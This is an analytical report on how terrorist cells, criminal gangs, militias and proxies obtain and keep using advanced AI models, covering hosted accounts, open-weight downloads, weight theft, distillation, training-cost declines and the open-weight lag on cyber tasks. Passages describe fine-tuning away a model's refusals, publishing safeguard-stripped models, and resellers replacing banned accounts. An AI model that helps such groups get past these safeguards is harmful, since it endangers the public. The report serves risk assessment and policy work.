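# How advanced AI capabilities spread to non-state groups, and what it takes to keep them working

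## What a group must acquire, run and maintain

A non-state actor is a person or group that acts outside any government's control, from a lone individual to an armed organisation with thousands of members. Companies already build advanced AI systems, so a non-state actor does not have to build its own, but it must be able to get hold of one, run it and keep it useful. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and the risk teams of the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern.

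What a group can do with a capable model can change a lot in the year after obtaining it. A chatbot account takes minutes to open and can help with research immediately, but a year later the company may have closed the account or put a better model behind it at no extra cost to the group. A downloaded model will run the same way in a year if someone maintains the machines, but the defences it is used against will probably have changed.

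### The parts of an AI system

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of connected calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Developers train the model by passing huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

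According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first and most compute-intensive phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Frontier training is out of reach even for states with little existing AI capability, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of national AI capability, so it is out of reach for a militia too.

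A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Because that level changes, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or training compute (the computation used once to produce a model). A model can fall behind the frontier without getting any worse. Most groups need only a model that is good enough for the task at hand, which is often much less capable than a frontier model.

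Running a trained model, which is called inference, uses compute every time, and using more compute can produce better results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which success on cyber tasks rose with the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) that testers allowed. Two groups with the same model may therefore have different capabilities, because the richer one can afford to run it for longer.

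People use either hosted or open-weight models. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, where the provider can monitor use and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall them. Zhang borrows a relevant distinction from cybersecurity between infrastructure that an attacker owns and infrastructure that an intermediary owns and can take back. A group that runs downloaded weights on rented servers falls between the two, because it has its own copy of the model but the server owner can cut off its access to the servers.

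The best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones. The Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, showed that the gap can narrow quickly. But *Sovereign by necessity?* also cites a joint British and American government evaluation in which the gap on cyber tasks was still large enough to matter.

Fine-tuning and agent software can both change what a model can do after its main training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset to specialise the model or alter its behaviour. Agent software, also called scaffolding, is ordinary code around the model that gives it memory, a web browser and other tools, so that it can work through multi-step tasks with little supervision.

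Developers use safeguards to prevent misuse. They build some into the weights, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by removing dangerous material from the data before training. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, or staff who watch for suspicious accounts. Someone who downloads a model gets only the safeguards in its weights, and those don't always last. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals. They regard filtering training data as one of the most durable defences, although a user can still supply the missing information when running the model. They have a stake in openness, since their framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, a developer that releases open-weight models.

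Hosted models can be unsafe too. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorist use of technology, found that three in five AI models failed its terrorism safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. But the provider of a hosted model can still notice misuse afterwards and shut the account.

### From a model to an effect

A group must acquire a model, run it, keep it useful, and turn its output into an effect in the world. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists a developer's inputs as data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. A group that takes over a finished model does not have to supply the algorithms or most of the data. It still needs money, compute, some data about its particular task, staff, an organisation to direct them, and perhaps outside support.

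Acquisition can be the cheapest stage. Zhang puts one consumer subscription to a frontier model at $20 a month in April 2026, and an open-weight model costs nothing beyond the download and disk space. Getting a model that its developer has kept private is much harder, and a group would need help from an insider or a sponsor. Models are otherwise easy to acquire because, as Sastry and colleagues explain, they are intangible and easy to share, like data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold.

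A group that uses a hosted model needs only someone who can ask good questions, because the provider supplies the compute and the engineers, but a group that runs its own copy must find both. Zhang puts the price of a single high-end AI chip at roughly $40,000, and Tse and colleagues judge that the largest open-weight models take so much compute and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Smaller models run on ordinary devices, and Kembery (2024) argued in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that their spread would weaken rules that depend on large, trackable computing clusters. A group can therefore choose between a weaker model that it can run in private and a stronger one that requires expensive hardware or a provider's permission.

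Hosted and downloaded models differ most in how they are maintained. The provider of a hosted model keeps it current through continual fine-tuning and links to databases of recent facts, so the group's upkeep (the continuing spending, work and access that keep a capability useful) consists mostly of keeping its access. The developer of a downloaded model can neither switch off the group's copy nor improve it. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix reaches open-weight copies only if the people who run them choose to install it. This is bad for safety, because a group is unlikely to install a patch that restricts what it can do. It also means that the group must find each newer release itself and get it working, which requires regular funding and staff who stay.

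Conversion varies more than any other stage. A model produces text, code, images or actions on a computer. For a fraudster a convincing message is most of the way to the effect. For someone planning a physical attack a good plan is still only a plan, and the group needs materials, people and tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that comes from practice or from other people and that written instructions don't fully convey. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, express the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as a product:

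expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise the first two terms. They claim only a "realistic possibility" that it will increase severity, because physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain. They warn against reading these judgements, which concern direction, as claims that the effects are large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the strength of the remaining material barriers to chemical and biological weapons as difficult to assess. Their strength is probably the most important open question about conversion, since the worst outcomes depend on it.

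A group does not have to do all of this itself. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result, which people without that skill then download and use. Assessors who check only whether a cell could modify a model will therefore miss cells that use a model someone else has modified.

### Who the groups are

Non-state actors differ in size, money, secrecy and patience, and the differences decide which stage gives them trouble. (Zhang grades actors on six such attributes, for use in tests of models before release.)

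An individual has little money and no one to share the work with. Some attacks need very little money. Zhang estimates that the 2010 stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms cost at most $75. Working alone helps an individual keep a plan secret, but it has traditionally meant having nobody to ask for advice. AI reduces that disadvantage. Kempkey and colleagues write that it combines the adaptability of human guidance with the security of working alone. How much that helps depends on what the person already knows. Zhang gives the example of a radicalised microbiologist with access to a shared university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months to spend. A model adds little to this person's knowledge of biology but might help more with planning.

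A small cell has a handful of members, usually under informal leadership. Members can divide the work a little, but each extra person is another who might reveal the plan. Budgets are small. Zhang draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. That amount would pay for years of subscriptions but only one high-end chip. Timelines vary widely. In 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about 5% involved less than a day of planning, one in five took no more than ten days, and 98% were over within three years.

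Criminal businesses want income, so they are impatient about any single job even though they are committed to the trade in the long run. Zhang describes a group of five with rented infrastructure, moderate funds and a time horizon of about a week. The group is skilled with AI but knows little about its targets, so a model is most useful for filling those gaps, which is nearly the opposite of the microbiologist's case. At the larger end, Zhang places the campaigns of the ransomware gang Conti in the range of $1 million to $10 million. A business of that size can pay specialists and treat upkeep as an ordinary expense.

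An armed group that holds territory can have hundreds or thousands of members. Its existence is public knowledge, so it mainly needs to hide its plans and suppliers. It can give people full-time roles, survive failures and teach recruits what earlier members learned. Zhang cites research that links the lethality of terrorist organisations to their size and their connections with other groups. However, a group that holds territory may be short of what a large model needs, such as reliable electricity and engineers.

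State-backed proxies are borderline non-state actors because they take a government's money, weapons or training but keep their own command. A sponsor can supply almost any input a proxy lacks, though historically this has been slow. Kempkey and colleagues describe decades of sustained training, supply and funding behind proxy networks. The proxy also comes to depend on its sponsor, which can withdraw support much as a provider can close an account.

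A group's spending alone is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, by Zhang's figures. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme, more than seventy times as much, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed far fewer people. Aum had the funds and the patience but still fell short at conversion.

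### One use or continuing use

Some harms require a capability to work only once. In November 2025, a deadly explosion struck near the Red Fort in New Delhi. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. This doesn't establish that the cell would have failed without the model, since people were building bombs before chatbots existed. But a one-time use like this requires access only during preparation, so closing the account afterwards would not have affected the attack.

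A group running a sustained campaign needs the capability repeatedly. For *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in north-east Nigeria. They said the group had used major frontier systems since 2023 to work with captured weapons, study failed attacks and tighten its security. Their testimony is retrospective and doesn't measure how much more effective the group became. It is still informative about the pattern of use, which brought small gains over a long period. Such gains require steady access and members who know what to ask.

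The longer a group needs access, the more likely it is to lose it. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 10% chance each month of losing its access and cannot replace it. The chance that it still has access is about 98% after a week and about 28% after a year (0.9^12). If the group could open a new account or repair a server within days, its chance of having access after a year would be almost as high as after a week. Upkeep matters largely because it lets a group replace what it loses, and a group planning a single attack can mostly do without that ability.

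The distinction is about how long the capability has to keep working, which doesn't always match how long the harm lasts. A single attack can take months of preparation with a model's help, as in the microbiologist's case. A campaign can also continue after the group loses access to the model. Former Boko Haram members told Juelich that AI played an important role in how the group learned to weaponise drones. Closing the group's accounts now would cut off further advice, but the members who learned the skill would keep it and could teach it to others.

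## Why the cost of a given capability falls

Training a leading model costs far more than a militia could pay, but the cost of training another model to the same level falls every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that in 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to 93% accuracy on a standard collection of photographs called ImageNet. In 2021 it cost $5. The cost of training language models has fallen in a similar way. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

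### Cheaper chips and better methods

Pilz and colleagues trace the fall in cost to two causes. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more calculations. Between 2006 and 2021, the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, or grew about 1.4x a year. Training methods also improve, so a developer needs fewer calculations to get the same result. The number of calculations needed to train an ImageNet classifier to the same performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

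Their model joins the two. A developer invests i dollars, hardware converts the money into b operations, and algorithms convert the operations into performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

Here f_h is hardware price-performance, f_a is algorithmic efficiency, and f_c combines the two into what Pilz and colleagues call compute efficiency. Performance means a measured score, such as the classifier's accuracy. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems, and it may appear abruptly even when the score rises smoothly.

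Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply because hardware lowers the price of each operation and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations as last year, and the same performance needs only a third as many, the cost falls by a factor of 4.2. The ImageNet figures provide a rough check. Yearly gains of 1.4x and 2.5x combine to 3.5x, or about 150-fold over four years, and the actual fall was a little over 200-fold.

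If the rate stays constant, the cost of a fixed capability after t years is

C(t) = C0 / g^t

where C0 is the cost today and g is the factor by which the cost falls each year. Take a capability that costs $100 million to train. With hardware improving 1.4x a year and algorithms 3x, g is 4.2 and the cost reaches $1 million after about 3.2 years. If algorithms improve 6x a year, g is 8.4 and it takes about 2.2 years.

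| Algorithmic gain per year | g, with hardware at 1.4x | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 3x | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6x | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| 10x | 14 | 1.7 |
| 60x | 84 | 1.0 |

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ thirtyfold, from 2x to 60x, but the wait varies much less, from four and a half years at the slowest rate to one year at the fastest.

A ransomware gang the size of Conti could afford $1 million, but a small cell could not. The training cost would take 5.3 years to fall to a small cell's budget of $50,000 at the slower of the example's two rates, or 3.6 years at the faster. The formula covers only computing, not salaries, data or failed runs. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a large training run is a difficult engineering job that needs talented researchers, however cheap chips become.

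### How fast algorithms improve

Nobody has a reliable figure for algorithmic progress. The lower estimates come mostly from studies of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data. The most commonly cited, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, estimates that required compute fell about 3x a year from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, also from a 2024 study. Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, quotes a guess of about 4x from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3x from Gundlach and colleagues, who used the prices of open models and divided out the effect of cheaper hardware.

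Estimates for recent models are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimates 16x to 60x a year for models from 2023 to 2025. The estimate includes post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. It also measures catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, which is what matters to a follower. But the calculation fits a line through the models that used the least compute for their level, so it describes the most efficient followers and probably overstates progress for a typical one.

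*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a more direct test, looking for newer models that matched an older frontier model with less training compute. The reductions in compute ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of around 10x a year. The paper has few cases and calls the method "quite unreliable".

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress might come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a small group would benefit less than this rate implies, because it can read about a new algorithm for free but would have to obtain the data.

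Small training runs may benefit less from algorithmic progress. An earlier estimate put the algorithmic gain over ten years at 22,000x, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain depends heavily on the size of the run. For a tiny run of 10^16 operations, it could be only 20x, less than the 32x that better chips alone would deliver in a decade. At larger scales, most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. A million-dollar run uses far more than 10^16 operations, so this result doesn't overturn the worked example, but it is a reason to trust the formula less as the budget shrinks towards what an individual could spend.

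For estimating how soon a follower could train its own model, it looks cautious to assume that the cost of training to a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, and a factor of 10 looks plausible. At either rate, the cost would fall to a hundredth of its starting level within a few years.

### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

Cheaper training helps the largest companies as well as everyone else. A given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same investment buys more performance than before and the biggest spenders can reach levels that nobody has reached.

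Heim and Pilz illustrate the effect of efficiency gains with three actors who want the same capability. A company with an enormous budget gets it first, a company with a moderate budget gets it after further efficiency gains, and an individual gets it last. By then the first company has much better capabilities. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the work, calls the interval before many poorer groups can reproduce a capability the "critical period", which defenders can use to prepare.

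The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, which understates the leaders' advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used for the largest training runs is growing about 5x a year. Over the 3.2 years of the worked example, that is roughly 170 times more compute, before counting better algorithms. The leaders also keep more of their methods secret than they used to. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Followers' costs may therefore fall more slowly than the leaders' costs.

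Whether the leaders' advantage protects anyone depends on the task, because some tasks have a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and further progress hardly matters. Much of what a fraudster needs is probably similar, since a better model adds little once a model can write a convincing message in the victim's language.

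In a contest between attackers and defenders, the defender's model matters too. A company with a stronger model may find and fix flaws in its software before an attacker with a weaker model can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere. In biology, even a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a somewhat weaker model.

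### Waiting for somebody else's model

The basic model also assumes that actors can use only the models they train themselves, an assumption that Pilz and colleagues later drop. It is nearly always false for non-state groups, which can wait for a company to release an open-weight model with the capability they want. The relevant delay is then the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Current estimates of this lag are in months, and the group pays nothing towards the training.

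In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many AI benchmarks. For each day, Epoch counted the lag from the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This method favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of the resampled versions of the data. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

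The longer figure is probably closer to the truth. The best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gap is about seven months of progress. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a three-month lag, so open models have recently fallen slightly further behind on this index.

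Epoch also gives reasons its method may understate the gap. Leading companies don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows this difference in a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs between languages, they scored 42% and 78%. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

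### The lag on cyber tasks

A general index can hide differences between fields, so the lag on a dangerous skill may be longer or shorter than the average. The lag is best measured for cyber capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

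The range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, from problems for someone with a technical background but little security experience to problems for people with over ten years in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier, and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched one from five months earlier. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from just under seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did worse than an older closed model that was behind the cyber frontier even when it was new.

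AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The tests also can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. AISI did not tune the open models for maximum performance, so it probably slightly underestimates what they can do. Its networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes both open and closed models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-defended company. The estimate applies only to cyber tasks, and AISI cautions that it doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

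The next major open-weight release, Kimi K3, did not close that gap. In the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 28.5 for the strongest American models. The difference was larger on a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into working exploits. The best closed models gained the ability to run any code on the target, the most serious result, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. These results are preliminary, and the estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based on the exploit test alone.

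According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the top open-weight model on its cyber index by October 2026, GLM-5.3, scored about as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, but Epoch's index uses different tests, about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model constructs exploits. This makes it hard to tell whether the cyber lag is still shrinking. A lag of about half a year fits most of the evidence.

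### What could lengthen the lag

The open-weight lag depends on companies choosing to publish their models. Some developers already keep their best models on their own servers. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through the company, although Alibaba has openly released many other models. If every developer stopped publishing, groups could still use the copies they had downloaded, but the lag would grow by a month every month.

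Training costs would then matter again, though mainly through other companies. A militia doesn't need to afford a training run if a small firm somewhere can and is willing to publish the result. The access effect steadily increases the number of such firms. As a rough illustration from Epoch's data, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 used about a tenth as much training compute, although Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. A ban on publication in one country would do little if firms elsewhere could catch up this cheaply.

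A group that wants to run a model entirely on its own equipment may have to wait longer. The best open-weight models are large, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on consumer gaming graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year, and most armed groups last much longer than that. But the finding predates the largest cyber gains of 2026, and a small model that matches a frontier model on benchmarks may still do worse at long tasks.

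### The price of a finished task

A free model can still be expensive to use. If users run models for longer to get better results, the price of each token can fall while the bill for a finished task rises. If this continues, the best performance could stay beyond small groups even after the weights are public. The useful price is therefore the cost of a success:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success per attempt

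AISI reported that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It also compared pairs of models on narrow tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

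V4-Pro was about 70 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token, but about 45 times cheaper per completed task. GLM-5.2 was less than twice as cheap as Opus 4.6 per token, but about two and a half times as cheap per task. The comparison is loose because the network runs and the narrow tasks are different tests, but in both cases token prices were a poor guide to the cost of a task. AISI used other providers for the open models, so its real costs may have differed from the advertised prices.

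The objection is strongest for tasks that one of the models sometimes fails, which these figures leave out. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in 1 attempt out of 10, and the best closed models did it in 6 or 7. K3 would therefore need ten attempts per success on average, against about one and a half for the closed models, so each K3 run would have to cost a sixth or a seventh as much to break even. Each failed attempt on a real network would also give the defenders another chance to notice. Extra spending doesn't help if the chance of success is close to zero, as it may be for K3 on the most serious browser exploits.

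Rising inference spending makes the hardest tasks expensive at first, but a given task doesn't stay among the hardest for long, and its price then falls. Four months after Opus 4.6 came out, GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's narrow tasks at 40% of the cost per task. In January 2025, Epoch AI described the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1, then about a month old, at a thirtieth of the cost.

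Some difficult tasks are already affordable. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. An individual might be put off by that price, which is fifty times that of a monthly chatbot subscription, but a cell with $50,000 could pay it many times over.

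## Routes by which a group can obtain a capable model

A group can obtain a capable model by opening an account with a provider, downloading open weights, stealing private ones, distilling a model from somebody else's, training its own, or getting help from a company insider or a state. The most important difference between these routes is whether the group gets its own copy of the model, which nobody can take back, or only permission to use someone else's.

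### Hosted accounts

An ordinary account costs about $20 a month, needs no engineers and usually gives the group each better model as the provider releases it, but whoever runs the servers can see the group's activity. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, a developer whose customers use its own service can see what they ask, who they claim to be, where they connect from and how they behave over time. If customers reach the same model through a cloud company such as Amazon, the cloud company sees all this and the developer may see little or none of it, because cloud companies promise their customers privacy. A firm may therefore miss a suspicious pattern on its servers that another firm would recognise.

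Groups that can't open an account in their own name, because the provider has banned them or doesn't serve their country, may be able to use somebody else's. CNAS describes a mature market in unauthorised access to American models, mostly for Chinese customers. The largest reseller of access to Anthropic's model Claude had completed over 50,000 transactions, and another large reseller listed the cost of banned accounts among its operating expenses. A ban interrupts a customer's access only briefly, because the reseller replaces the account.

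A shared account is less private than an ordinary one because the reseller may be able to read the prompts. The reseller can also cut the customer off, as can the owner of a stolen account who notices the theft. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to its hosted OpenAI models, which customers had used to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which suggests that such a business is hard to shut down permanently.

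Customers don't always know whose model they are using. In September 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Moonshot of secretly passing its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. One request was about a person whom hundreds of cameras had tracked through Chengdu, and Anthropic judged that the user who sent it was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. A militia could also misjudge who will read its prompts.

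A government can also end access for reasons unconnected with the group. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over concerns that China and other blacklisted countries could use them. Anthropic then disabled public access to both worldwide (Kundu, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). Some early testers, including Cisco, kept their preview access, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its own (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Two weeks after the order, Anthropic was restoring access for selected organisations with the government's permission (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). An armed group that had built its work around one of these models would have had to find a substitute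 immediately and would probably not have regained access.

### Open-weight downloads

A downloaded open-weight model is free and outside the developer's control, and users can remove its built-in safeguards. Open models are usually weaker than closed ones, but on some dangerous subjects the difference has been very small. Zhang describes tests that OpenAI ran before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A good score on such a test does not prove skill in a laboratory, and these models are now more than a year old. Still, a group that wanted this kind of advice in 2025 would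 have lost almost nothing by choosing an open model.

A group that has no suitable hardware can rent it, or pay a cloud company that already runs the model. CNAS points out that the large American cloud companies offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot as a service. Relying on a cloud company brings back some of the risks of a hosted account, since the company can refuse the customer. The group can then move to another host that offers the same model, which is rarely possible when the developer of a closed model withdraws it.

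A group that uses a model unmodified might switch to a newer release in an afternoon, but a group that has fine-tuned the old model and built agent software around it has to redo much of that work.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a private model's weights has their own copy to use, like someone who downloads an open model, but the stolen model is more capable. RAND, an American research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the thief can run or fine-tune the model immediately, without paying for any of the research behind it. But when the developer releases a successor, the thief has to steal that too to keep up.

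*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts possible thieves into five tiers of "operational capacity". Each tier describes the resources behind a single operation, so a capable gang can fall into a low tier when it makes a careless, untargeted attempt.

| Tier | People | Maximum budget | Time | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional experience in security | $1,000 | Several days | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
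| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals | $1 million | Several months | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in several professions, such as hacking and human intelligence | $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
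| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | $1 billion | Years | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Non-state groups can plausibly reach OC3, where RAND places world-renowned criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees. Most individuals and small cells belong in the two lower tiers, unless one of them works for the target. A gang with Conti's budget could match the spending of an OC4 operation, but it would lack a state's legal cover and ability to intercept communications. A state-backed proxy might get these from its sponsor, but the state would then be carrying out much of the theft itself.

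A group at OC3 could make a serious attempt to steal a model's weights. RAND listed 38 techniques that could help with such a theft and, after consulting experts, judged that eight were feasible for states but probably not for anyone at OC1 to OC3. This suggests that the more capable non-state actors could use most of the rest. However, the ratings are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, and a technique counts as successful if it brings the attacker one step closer to the weights. A real theft would take several such steps, probably against a better-defended company, so the ratings don't measure the odds of a complete theft. The experts disagreed about many of the more exotic techniques but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

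Security has improved since 2024, but it is hard to say by how much. According to CNAS, American developers have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programmes to detect disloyal staff. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found that these efforts were still largely voluntary, and that competitive pressure and differences between companies raised doubts about whether self-regulation was enough.

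RAND also defined five security levels, one for each tier, so a company at level 3 should be able to withstand an OC3 operation. In the follow-up report, on protecting research secrets, RAND judges that a company could reach level 3 for those secrets while keeping a recognisable corporate structure. Levels 4 and 5 could involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities at level 5 to protect models from the most capable states. A company could therefore stop most non-state thieves with level 3 security, but it has to choose to pay for it. The proposal for level 5 does not show that anyone has reached the lower levels.

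A thief might take know-how instead of weights. Most groups could only sell a stolen recipe for training a frontier model, because they lack the compute and engineers to use it. But RAND points out that methods for fine-tuning a finished model or building agent software around it are relatively cheap to apply and could let a small team, or even one person, get more out of a public model.

### Distillation

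Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends a stronger "teacher" model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. The developer can also use the teacher to remove errors from the student's training data, or to grade the student's attempts so that training reinforces the good ones. The student gains part of the teacher's ability even though its developer never had the teacher's weights.

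Distillation is often legitimate, as when companies distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026, however, Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, attributes over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Kundu, Anthropic told two US senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. In September Anthropic attributed another 23 million exchanges, made from May to July through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, to Moonshot alone.

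These figures all come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. In an advisory of 8 September, US agencies also accused six Chinese firms of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. But neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much the practice contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

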